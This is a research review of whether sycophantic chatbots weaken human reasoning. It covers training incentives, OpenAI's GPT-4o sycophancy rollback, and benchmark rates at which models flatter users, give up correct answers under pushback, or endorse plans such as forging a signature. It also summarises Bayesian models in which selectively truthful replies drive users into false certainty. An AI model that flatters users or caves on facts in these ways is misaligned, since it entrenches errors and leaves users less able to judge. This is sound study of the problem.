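# Sycophantic AI assistants and the loss of human reasoning skills: the argument and its evidence

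## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

People now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help with calculations, arguments and decisions. These assistants tend to agree with their users and praise them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to the skill-atrophy argument, people who rely on such assistants become worse at reasoning, mathematics and judgement when they work without them. The argument combines several claims from education research, cognitive psychology and work on AI risk, and some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

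Suppose a student adding one half and one third tells an assistant that the answer is two fifths, because 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 3 = 5. An agreeable assistant replies that this looks right and offers the next problem. A correcting assistant points out that two fifths is less than the half the student started with, and asks how adding something could make a number smaller. An answer-giving assistant writes only 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6.

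The student still believes a false rule after the agreeable reply, but has a true answer, and possibly nothing else, after the answer-giving one. These are different problems, and most of the evidence of lost skill concerns assistants that give correct answers. Much less of it concerns assistants that agree with wrong ones.

### Agreement, flattery and answers on demand

Definitions of sycophancy differ in which assistants they cover. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a 2021 description by the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which sycophants aim to please someone in the short term and disregard the later consequences. It also cites the definition from Sharma and colleagues that has since become popular, which is a language model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. The answer-giving assistant fits Cotra's description, because a student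 who wants to finish the homework is happy to receive 5/6, but it doesn't fit Sharma's, because 5/6 is true and contradicts what the student believed. For questions about skill, the most useful definition of sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user where accuracy or good advice calls for something else. This is close to Sharma's definition but also covers advice, where there may be no single true answer.

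Sycophantic agreement means endorsing a user's mistaken claim or plan. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies the term only when a model echoes a false claim despite giving the correct answer to a neutral question. By that test, an assistant that endorses a wrong sum because it cannot add fractions is not sycophantic, and neither is one that agrees with a student's correct answer of 5/6. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that politeness and cooperation can look like sycophancy but still help the user.

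Flattery is unearned praise, and it can come with any of the three replies. "What a clever approach" might come before either the correction or the agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) sorts such praise by whether it targets the person, the process or the outcome, and found that most of it targeted outcomes. Flattery about outcomes is hard to separate from agreement, since telling someone that a weak proof is excellent more or less endorses the proof.

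Studies also measure sycophancy in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some: agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they framed a request for advice. Agreement with false claims is most directly relevant to mathematics. Endorsement of plans and actions is more relevant to judgement, where the right reply is also harder to determine.

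Answers on demand are complete solutions that an assistant supplies whenever the user asks, whether or not it also flatters or agrees with the user. The opposite is guided help, where the assistant offers hints, questions or feedback but leaves the main reasoning to the user, as the correcting assistant did with its question.

Sycophancy and answers on demand may well have a common cause, since both please the user immediately. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, complain that developers tune assistants to solve tasks eagerly with minimal involvement from the user, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) locates the danger in AI "optimized to minimize immediate cognitive friction". Even if the cause is shared, the two might do different damage and need different remedies. For example, a developer could stop an assistant from ever endorsing a wrong sum and leave it just as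 willing to do the whole worksheet.

### The five steps

Laid out as a chain, the argument has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Assistants agree too readily. To test this, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a user's mistaken view attached, and count how often the answer moves towards the mistake.
2. Users trust these assistants and return to them. People have to prefer the agreeable assistant and keep coming back to it, which a single pleasant conversation cannot show.
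3. Users reason and check less, or keep their errors. The evidence has to come from what users do. Researchers can plant wrong answers and see who follows them, or see whether a mistake survives the conversation.
4. Unaided performance falls. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the assistant, so the test has to exclude it, and there has to be a comparable group that worked without it or with a different kind.
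5. The fall lasts and accumulates. This takes repeated tests of the same people over months or years. A poor score ten minutes after the chatbot disappears might reflect nothing more than an interrupted way of working.

Step 3 involves both cognitive offloading and over-reliance, which often go by the same name. Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. It is not necessarily harmful. Chalkidis and Søgaard give the example of adults who already know arithmetic and use a calculator with little or no loss of ability. Over-reliance is following an assistant's output when it is wrong or unhelpful. Someone who gives a tool only the tasks it gets right can offload a lot of work with hardly any over-reliance.

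The argument also has a weak step, because unaided performance could fall even if assistants never agreed with a mistake. Getting correct answers on demand might be enough to cause the decline. A trial in which people do worse after using an answer-giving assistant therefore supports the claim that AI use can weaken a skill, but it doesn't show whether sycophancy contributed. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary how agreeable the assistant is and then test people without it.

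### Two routes to harm

One way sycophancy can weaken reasoning is by leaving errors uncorrected. A student who thinks fractions are added by adding the tops and the bottoms will conclude that a quarter plus a quarter is two eighths, and may not notice that two eighths is still a quarter. In *The Yes-Bot Problem*, the education researcher Punya Mishra describes how such mistakes compound over a conversation as the student builds on the error and the assistant elaborates on it, with the novices who most need help least able to see what has happened. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related problem, in which students defer to feedback without realising that it depends on their own earlier answers, and so mistake it for a second opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a theoretical and experimental case that information shaped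 by a user's hypothesis raises the user's confidence without bringing them any closer to the truth.

The other route is lack of practice. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, compare chatbots with earlier software. A spreadsheet made its user write assumptions down as formulas, and a search engine returned sources that the user had to compare. A chatbot collapses those steps into one response, so on this view the user no longer gets the practice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two losses. Repeated delegation can displace practice of the skill itself, and users can also stop doing the reasoning they would need to assess the output. The second loss seems more worrying, because users who stop checking lose the means of noticing when the assistant is wrong. Someone who delegates the sum but still asks whether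 5/6 is plausible keeps using some number sense.

The routes overlap a little, because finding and repairing a mistake is practice, and an agreeable assistant takes some of that away too. The answer-giving assistant largely avoids the error route, since its student at least finds out that two fifths was wrong. But even a perfectly truthful assistant could do harm by depriving students of practice.

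### What "worse" can mean

Writers on medical training have the clearest terms for the possible damage. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, and Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, both distinguish deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Deskilling, or skill loss, is a decline in an ability the person already had, as when an adult who could once add fractions no longer can. Never-skilling, or missed learning, is the failure to build an ability for lack of practice. Mis-skilling is learning a skill wrongly, as when a student masters the wrong rule. Tsim and colleagues stress that such a flawed competency looks like real learning.

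The word "atrophy" properly describes only skill loss, and studies of students learning new material mostly provide evidence about missed learning. Age and occupation are poor guides to which one is at stake. A professional programmer learning an unfamiliar code library is still forming that skill, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Showing skill loss also requires measuring the skill before and after AI use. A survey at one point in time can link heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking, but it does not establish a decline, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) states.

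Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, and it can deteriorate while ability stays the same. People can also be overconfident without using AI. Tsim and colleagues cite research on 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which 95 to 98 per cent overestimated their performance. Anyone who blames an assistant for poor calibration therefore has to show that its users are more overconfident than comparable people who don't use it.

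### Performance with the tool and learning that outlasts it

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer to new situations, and performance as the temporary fluctuations seen during or just after practice. Either can change without the other. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that found no food until day 11 made as many errors up to then as rats that never found any, but once food appeared, they almost immediately matched the rats that had been fed every time. They had been learning the maze even while their behaviour looked aimless. Performance can also improve without a matching gain in learning. People who practise one thing repeatedly in a block usually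 do better during the session than people who spread the practice out, but remember less later.

Fan puts the distinction into symbols. Let *Y* be the output a person produces with the assistant, and let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be what the person can do without it before and after a period of use. Learning is then the change Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, where the later measurement includes retention over time and performance on new problems. Suppose the student learning fractions hands in twenty correct sums using the answer-giving assistant. *Y* is perfect. Δ*K* could be positive if the student studied each line of working, zero if the student copied, or negative if some earlier skill has faded.

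Better marks, quicker code and more polished essays measure how well people perform with an assistant, so they cannot show whether people are learning or losing skills. Trials have found assisted scores rising while unaided scores fell, but the researchers could see this only because they measured both. People's own impressions are not a reliable substitute for unaided tests, since Soderstrom and Bjork report that learners tend to take good performance during practice as a sign of lasting learning.

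Knowing which assistant someone had also doesn't show how much of the thinking they did. Fan separates that share from the kind of help a system offers. One student can click through hints without thinking, while another can attempt the sum first and use the answer-giving assistant only to check it.

### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

The education version of the argument is the most precise about sycophancy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) starts from the idea that learners need "corrective friction", meaning supportive feedback that exposes a misconception and repairs it. It calls a tutor educationally unsafe to the extent that the tutor makes lasting misconceptions, misplaced confidence or over-reliance more likely. The paper focuses on a narrow failure, in which a tutor has reason to correct a false claim but backs down when the student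 pushes back, perhaps by saying that the class notes agree or by asking not to hear that the answer is wrong. It considers the objections that this is a matter of product quality rather than safety, that deference to a teacher's conventions can be proper, and that blunt correction discourages some learners. It replies that tact and hedging are fine so long as the tutor does not endorse or blur the misconception. That seems right, but it limits the claim to misconceptions and confidence, and a general decline in reasoning over the years would need a further argument.

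Writers on AI risk make the broader claim. Chalkidis and Søgaard call deskilling an overlooked risk, based on a search of the proceedings of leading AI conferences. They found 10 articles on threats to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 in 2025, and none on deskilling in any year they covered. A keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss some work, but hardly enough to explain so few results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which also reports trials, presents deskilling as a form of misalignment, in which systems built for immediate helpfulness undermine the long-term abilities of the people they help. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "enfeeblement", a gradual erosion of human capability through many small and individually sensible decisions to delegate, in which lost skill increases dependence and dependence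 erodes skill further. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) likens skills to muscles and treats their loss as part of a hidden existential risk. The spiral of lost skill and dependence is the most ambitious form of the argument, and it assumes the lasting, accumulating decline of step 5, which is the hardest step to test.

In one version of the argument, made in forum essays on the decay of reasoning, the assistant is nearly always right and hardly needs to be sycophantic. Each correct answer makes double-checking seem a little less worthwhile, and users' habit of catching their own errors weakens.

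The history of tools gives one reason to doubt the argument. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) notes that people have always used artefacts to remember and calculate, and that this has often reorganised mental work rather than weakened it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further with their "extended mind" view, which holds that a reliably integrated tool is part of a person's cognitive system. On that view, testing people without the tool would be a bit like testing a carpenter without a saw. The comparison fails when the tool makes mistakes, because someone has to recognise them. *AI as Part of Self* also accepts that generative AI is a different kind of aid because it produces the explanations and weighs the alternatives itself. The paper attributes the risk to delegation without structure.

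Fan takes the main sceptical position, that no finding so far supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. Records of real use cover millions of conversations but do not show what users can do alone. Experiments do measure this, but they involve about a thousand people at most, and their results depend heavily on the setting. Evidence of harm at scale would be a link between heavy delegation and a weaker ability to remember what one has learned and apply it to new problems without help. The link would have to grow with use, remain after controlling for who chooses to delegate, and agree with experiments. Fan thinks a mixed result is more likely, with effects that differ by task, expertise and how people divide the thinking with the assistant.

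## How often AI assistants agree when they should not

The claim that assistants agree too readily is the easiest of the five steps to test because researchers don't need human subjects. They can send a model thousands of scripted messages and count how often it gives in. The count depends heavily on what the user is wrong about. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini usually keeps a correct answer after one mild challenge but often abandons it when the user keeps arguing. On questions about the user's own conduct, models from several companies take the user's side far more often than other people do.

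### How training rewards agreement

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains this model, first on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals and updates the model to make the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

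Training on human ratings can make an assistant sycophantic. Suppose people compare two replies to a student who has added two fractions incorrectly, and choose the agreeable reply slightly more often than they should. Each comparison has a tiny effect, but over a huge number of conversations the model drifts towards agreement, though nobody intended it. Even raters who want the right answer can contribute to this. Someone who cannot add fractions cannot tell which reply is correct, and may just pick the friendlier one.

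Early work by Sharma and colleagues, described in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found that people's ratings can favour responses that agree with the user even when these are no more truthful. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preference datasets used in training also reward replies that protect the user's self-image. Naveed and Fain saw a similar pattern in their own participants, who rated a version of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version.

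### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failure of this kind in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

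OpenAI's ChatGPT update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Using the ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a student who is told that a wrong sum is right has no reason to give one.

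OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the test users seemed to like the update. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it edited the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release.

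This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem. The A/B test is in some ways more instructive. Users' approval may have pushed the training in the wrong direction, and the update then passed this final check because users approved of it.

### Facts, opinions and feedback

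Researchers can test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's mistaken view, or by having the user question a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues included both tests in a set called SycophancyEval. The set also has a feedback test, in which the model assesses an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematical work after the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it.

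Naveed and Fain ran these and several other tests on GPT-5.4-mini. They compared its default behaviour with an accuracy-first version, instructed to judge claims on their merits, and two versions instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version made an incorrect change in 3.0 per cent of cases and the most sycophantic version in 9.7 per cent. When the user only questioned the answer, the rates were 4.2 and 15.4 per cent. The default model fell between the two on both tests, so it did not give in easily on factual questions.

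The default model did much worse in longer arguments. Naveed and Fain took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had a user repeatedly defend an incorrect or alternative answer. The default model ended with the right answer 59.6 per cent of the time, against 81.9 per cent for the accuracy-first version. On a general-knowledge test with no user to please, the default model scored 54.3 per cent and the accuracy-first version 53.0, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap.

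The other measures show how much the default rate varies with the kind of sycophancy:

| Measure for GPT-5.4-mini | Default | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's stated opinion (one of three opinion sets) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Validates the user in social situations | 78.4% | 50.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing without question | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Gives warmer feedback after the user says "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
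| Gives warmer feedback after the user says "I wrote" the work | 79.5% | 64.4% |

The opinion questions had two options, so a model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. The feedback comparisons exclude ties, so such a model's feedback would be warmer in about half of the rest.

Flattery and factual agreement did not increase together. Instructions to be strongly sycophantic made the model give up far more correct answers, but when a user said they liked the work, the model's feedback was no warmer than it was by default, perhaps because it was already almost as warm as it could be. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn that systems resistant to one form of sycophancy continue to show others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* likewise found that agreement and praise are separable inside language models. A model could therefore reject the student's two fifths, still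 call the attempt excellent, and get full marks on a test of factual agreement.

Mathematics also allows a test in which the user expresses no opinion. In a benchmark called BrokenMath, researchers give the model a false statement and ask for a proof. If asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always odd, a good assistant would point out that 1 + 3 = 4, while a sycophantic one would produce something that looks like a proof. The model has to find the mistake itself, and a model too weak to do so will also fail, so here too researchers need its answer to a neutral question.

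### Advice and personal conflicts

There is no answer key for whether someone behaved well, so researchers use other people's judgement as the standard. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human responses. Four were proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The 11,587 prompts included general requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts, and statements describing harmful or dishonest acts.

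On average the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, though this figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the individual models between 38 and 55 points above that. Cheng and colleagues give the average gap on these questions as 48. If that is also in percentage points, the average model endorsed the user's action about 87 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

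But the 87 per cent covers only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected what the user had done. For the median model, these were 885 of the 3,027 replies on general advice. Most replies contained no clear verdict, so the figure does not mean that nearly nine in ten people who ask a chatbot for advice are told they are right. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that the findings hold under other definitions, including ones that count implicit affirmation. They also note that their human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and so probably reflect American norms.

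The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the vote went against the writer, and the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate is zero because of how the posts were selected, and a reply counts as sycophantic even if it reflects a real difference in judgement from Reddit's voters. Affirmation is harder to excuse in the third set, which contained statements such as a plan to superimpose a former supervisor's signature on a document. The models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the replies that gave a verdict.

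Telling a model the same story from both sides is one way to test for sycophancy without relying on Reddit's verdict. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 conflicts and counted how often GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties. The default version did so in 24.6 per cent of pairs and the accuracy-first version in 19.4 per cent. Telling both parties "not the asshole" is hard to defend, whichever of them was right. Both rates are well below Cheng and colleagues' 51 per cent, which suggests that some of the cases they counted were honest disagreements with the forum, although the models and posts differ too much for a direct comparison.

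### Tutors under pressure

EduFrameTrap, the benchmark that Kasneci and Kasneci built to test tutoring, comes closest to the situation in the skill-atrophy argument. It covers 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In every dialogue a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes for agreement, and the tutor replies again. The student applies one of three kinds of pressure: claiming that notes or a teacher agree, asking not to be told they are wrong, or defending the mistake with real jargon that does not belong in the lesson, such as relativity in a question about introductory mechanics. The student also sounds tentative, plain or assertive. Combining the three kinds of pressure with the three levels of confidence gives nine versions of each misconception, or 3,240 dialogues.

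Kasneci and Kasneci tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 of the misconceptions. The two models endorsed or blurred the misconception at almost the same overall rate, 14.2 and 14.0 per cent, or about one dialogue in seven. They gave way to different things, though:

| Student's pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon from the wrong context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
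| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Some combinations of subject and student tactic produced much worse results than the averages. When the student used misplaced jargon, Claude accepted the misconception in 26.2 per cent of mathematics dialogues and 30.2 per cent of chemistry dialogues. GPT-5.2 yielded to pleas in 28.6 per cent of economics dialogues. Assertive students did not get more agreement. GPT-5.2's rates barely changed with the student's confidence, and Claude gave in to jargon most often when the student sounded tentative, in 27.0 per cent of cases against 12.3 and 14.3 per cent at the two higher confidence levels. These results suggest that sycophancy is not mainly deference to forceful people. Part of the explanation may be that advanced vocabulary leads a model to answer a more advanced question than the one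 in the lesson, which is a teaching failure but not quite the same as sycophancy.

Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the tutor's second reply, so the results do not show whether a tutor that failed had backed down or had been wrong from the start. A language model wrote the misconceptions and the students' reasoning, and real students may argue differently. As Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge, a tutor's failure on the benchmark does not show that a student would go on believing the error.

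Most of the uncertainty concerns the scoring. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both tutors and judges, and they disagreed on 11.7 per cent of the replies. Claude flagged 14.1 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies as sycophantic, while GPT-5.2 flagged none of them, so a study with GPT-5.2 as the only judge would have put its rate at zero. GPT-5.2 was also more lenient towards Claude's replies, flagging 5.3 per cent where Claude flagged 13.9 per cent, so its leniency towards itself may not be only favouritism.

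Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 disputed replies and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also audited a sample of replies that both judges had passed, and reclassed 10 of the 98 usable ones as sycophantic. If that proportion held for all the replies that both judges passed, the true rate would be nearer 23 per cent than the published 14. The higher figure is only a rough indication, because the sample is small and the relabelling was done by people arguing that the problem is serious. Still, it suggests that the published rate is too low by their own standard.

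### Telling tact from capitulation

The judges had the most trouble with replies that mixed reassurance, hedging, partial concession and correction. People also find these replies hard to judge, because a good tutor reassures and hedges too. "That's a really common way to think about it, and your notes may use a different convention" could be a kind opening to a correction, but if the reply ends there, the student leaves with the wrong rule.

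Some of the behavior these tests count as sycophantic is arguably useful. Kasneci and Kasneci, who accept tact and some deference to teachers, cite research showing that feedback can harm performance. Validation in particular is a poor measure of failure, because it is the accurate response to someone who did nothing wrong. Even the accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini validated users in half of its replies to social prompts.

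An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer. A student's sound argument should change a tutor's mind, and a model trained never to yield would also be a bad tutor. Naveed and Fain point to a method called BASIL, which is intended to separate sycophantic changes from justified ones. Tests avoid this difficulty if the pushback contains no new evidence or the question has a fixed correct answer. The results on facts and mathematics are therefore easier to interpret than those on advice, although the rates on advice are more striking.

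The claim that agreement can be useful is most convincing as a defence of high rates of validation and warmth, and least convincing for TruthfulQA, where GPT-5.4-mini finished 40 per cent of arguments without the right answer.

### Whether newer models agree less

The clearest sign of improvement is Anthropic's June 2026 report on its own models, which said that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also said that discouraging "wet blanket" replies had become slightly more common, which matters because a model can lower its sycophancy score simply by becoming more negative. Anthropic wrote that its more capable Opus and Mythos models were more aligned than Sonnet 5, but this was a judgement about their general behaviour and did not include a rate for sycophancy.

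The independent studies used different models and prompts, so they can't confirm a general decline. They do suggest where the problem remains. Giving up a correct answer after a single challenge was fairly uncommon in GPT-5.4-mini, tested in 2026, but the model still routinely inflated its feedback and accepted the user's framing uncritically. *ELEPHANT* found that attempts to reduce social sycophancy had mixed success. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions lowered every rate in their comparison with the default, but most users never write such instructions.

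GPT-5.4-mini is also one of OpenAI's smaller models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones. A stronger model should be better at noticing a false theorem. It may not be much better at resisting pressure, since GPT-5.2 was good at seeing through misplaced jargon but still gave in to students who asked not to be told they were wrong.

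## How agreement and ready-made answers could weaken a skill

An assistant that endorses a student's wrong sum doesn't immediately make the student worse at adding, so the skill-atrophy argument depends on some later effect on skill. Theories about the effects of agreement make exact predictions about beliefs, not skills. Lost practice is more directly related to skill, but most theories about it apply equally to an assistant that never flatters anyone.

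### How a rational user becomes sure of a wrong rule

In a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. They mostly test triples that fit the rule they already have in mind, so they rarely find out that it is too narrow. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, uses a version in which the true rule is that all three numbers are even. Batista and Griffiths tested real players, but their theory describes a perfect Bayesian, who revises her belief in each possible rule according to how well it predicted the evidence.

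The player tells the assistant her current guess, and the assistant replies with an example that fits it. She mistakes this for a random example of the true rule. That mistake is enough to make her more and more confident without bringing her closer to the truth.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the triples can only contain even numbers from 2 to 20. The true rule, "all even", allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples. The narrow rule, "even, rising by 2", allows only eight, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The player starts out thinking the true rule is 1,000 times as likely as the narrow one. If each triple is drawn at random from those the rule allows, the chance of seeing 2-4-6 is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the true one. Seeing 2-4-6 therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by 125, and so does every later triple that fits it.

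| What the player has seen | Odds on the narrow rule | Belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2-4-6 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 2-4-6 and one agreeing triple | about 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 2-4-6 and two agreeing triples | about 1,950 to 1 | 99.95% |

If she guesses the narrow rule and the assistant offers 8-10-12 and then 14-16-18, she ends up almost certain of something false. The assistant has told her nothing untrue, since both triples obey the true rule. But a random triple from the true rule would have refuted her guess 99.2 per cent of the time, because 992 of the 1,000 triples don't rise by 2. If she had known that the assistant was choosing triples to match her guess, her belief would have stayed at 11 per cent after seeing 8-10-12.

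### Why the average user learns nothing

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such players stays the same. Let *p*(*h*) be a player's belief in rule *h* after seeing 2-4-6, and *p*(*d*|*h*) the chance of triple *d* under that rule. The player states each guess with a probability equal to her belief in it, and the assistant draws a triple from the rule she states. Let *m*(*d*) be her overall chance of receiving triple *d*, the sum of *p*(*d*|*g*) × *p*(*g*) over all the guesses *g* she might state.

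By Bayes's rule, the player's new belief in *h* after receiving *d* is *p*(*d*|*h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *m*(*d*). Her average new belief is the sum, over all triples, of this value times the chance of receiving *d*. That chance is *m*(*d*), because the assistant samples from her own mixture of beliefs, so the *m*(*d*) terms cancel. This leaves *p*(*h*) times the sum of *p*(*d*|*h*), and that sum is 1. Her average new belief is therefore *p*(*h*), so her belief in *h* does not change on average.

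In a group of 9,000 players who each give the narrow rule an 11 per cent chance (one in nine), 1,000 state the narrow rule and receive a triple that fits it. The other 8,000 state the true rule and receive a random even triple, which happens to fit the narrow rule for 64 of them and refutes it for the other 7,936. Now 1,064 players give the narrow rule a 94 per cent chance and the rest have dropped it, so the average across all 9,000 is still 11 per cent. If an unbiased assistant had sent everyone random even triples, the average would have fallen below 1 per cent.

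At the start, every player slightly suspects that the narrow rule is right. As the rounds continue, about 1,000 players, or one in nine, become practically certain of it, while about 8,000 become practically certain of the true rule. Most players finish with the right answer, but only because most of them already leaned toward it.

The result depends on players stating guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 9,000 always stated the rule they thought most likely, they would say "all even", receive random even triples and soon converge on the truth. If they all stated the narrow rule because it is more noticeable, they would reach 94 per cent confidence in it after one reply. The second case seems closer to how people play Wason's game, so the theorem may understate the harm.

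### Users who know about the bias

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to longer conversations. The aim was to explain why some people who talk to a chatbot for weeks become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs. In the paper's model, a user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and in each round she voices one of them with a probability equal to her belief in it. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the true claim, and mentions one. In some replies it is impartial, picking a piece at random and reporting it truthfully. In the others it is sycophantic and says whatever will most strengthen the view she has just voiced, true or not.

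A user who trusts the bot changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 with each message, so twelve more messages for the false claim than for the true one take her from 50 per cent to over 99 per cent confidence in the false claim. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot and significantly more common when a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of all conversations spiralled. A bot that made random false claims produced fewer spirals than one that made false claims to please the user, so the harm comes partly from the feedback loop between the user's belief and the bot's replies.

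Restricting the bot to true statements reduced the danger but did not remove it, because the bot could still choose which true statement to mention. When the user states the false claim, an impartial bot supports it 40 per cent of the time. A sycophantic bot limited to true statements can support it 64 per cent of the time, because it needs only one of the two pieces of evidence to favour the claim.

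Warning users also helped only partly. The informed user in the model knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often its replies are sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely and has to estimate the true one from the conversation while trying to settle the original question. She spirals much less often than the trusting user, but when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies are sycophantic, she still spirals significantly more often than she would with an impartial bot. At higher rates she notices the sycophancy and discounts it. Cutting the rate from 90 to 50 per cent might therefore leave such users slightly worse off. They are also at greater risk from a sycophantic bot that tells the truth than from one that invents evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

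Chandra and colleagues treat this ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is too pessimistic in one respect, because she hears only from the bot, while real users can open a textbook or ask a friend. A stubborn person who barely changes their beliefs would also spiral more slowly than a rational one.

There is some evidence for the loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to chat logs containing delusional beliefs, and a model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. These logs can't show how often ordinary conversations go the same way. Whether a little sycophancy is safe is also unclear. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which uses equations for systems with feedback and noise, finds that sycophancy amplifies the user's starting belief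 only above a critical threshold, but Chandra and colleagues found extra spirals even at the lowest rate of sycophancy they tried.

### Wrong beliefs and lost skills

In both models, the user reasons flawlessly throughout. She ends up overconfident in a false belief, but she would recover as efficiently as ever if she were given unbiased evidence. Neither model can therefore show that sycophancy makes anyone worse at reasoning.

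They bear more directly on mis-skilling. The rule "add the tops and add the bottoms" is a belief, and a student who becomes sure of it will get sums wrong on her own. They also bear on calibration, and the same mathematics might apply to beliefs about oneself. Someone who says "I think I've got the hang of this" and hears only about the steps they got right could become sure of it on very little evidence. How far either problem goes depends on what else the student encounters. A marked exam or a cake that doesn't rise will eventually show her that a sum was wrong, but she may never get such clear feedback on a bad decision about a friendship.

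### The case for correction, and its costs

Kasneci and Kasneci base their argument for corrective friction on the view, from research into conceptual change, that learners replace a misconception only after confronting something that conflicts with it. The number puzzle fits this view, since a single triple such as 2-8-14 is enough to eliminate the narrow rule, while triples that agree with the rule only entrench it, however many there are.

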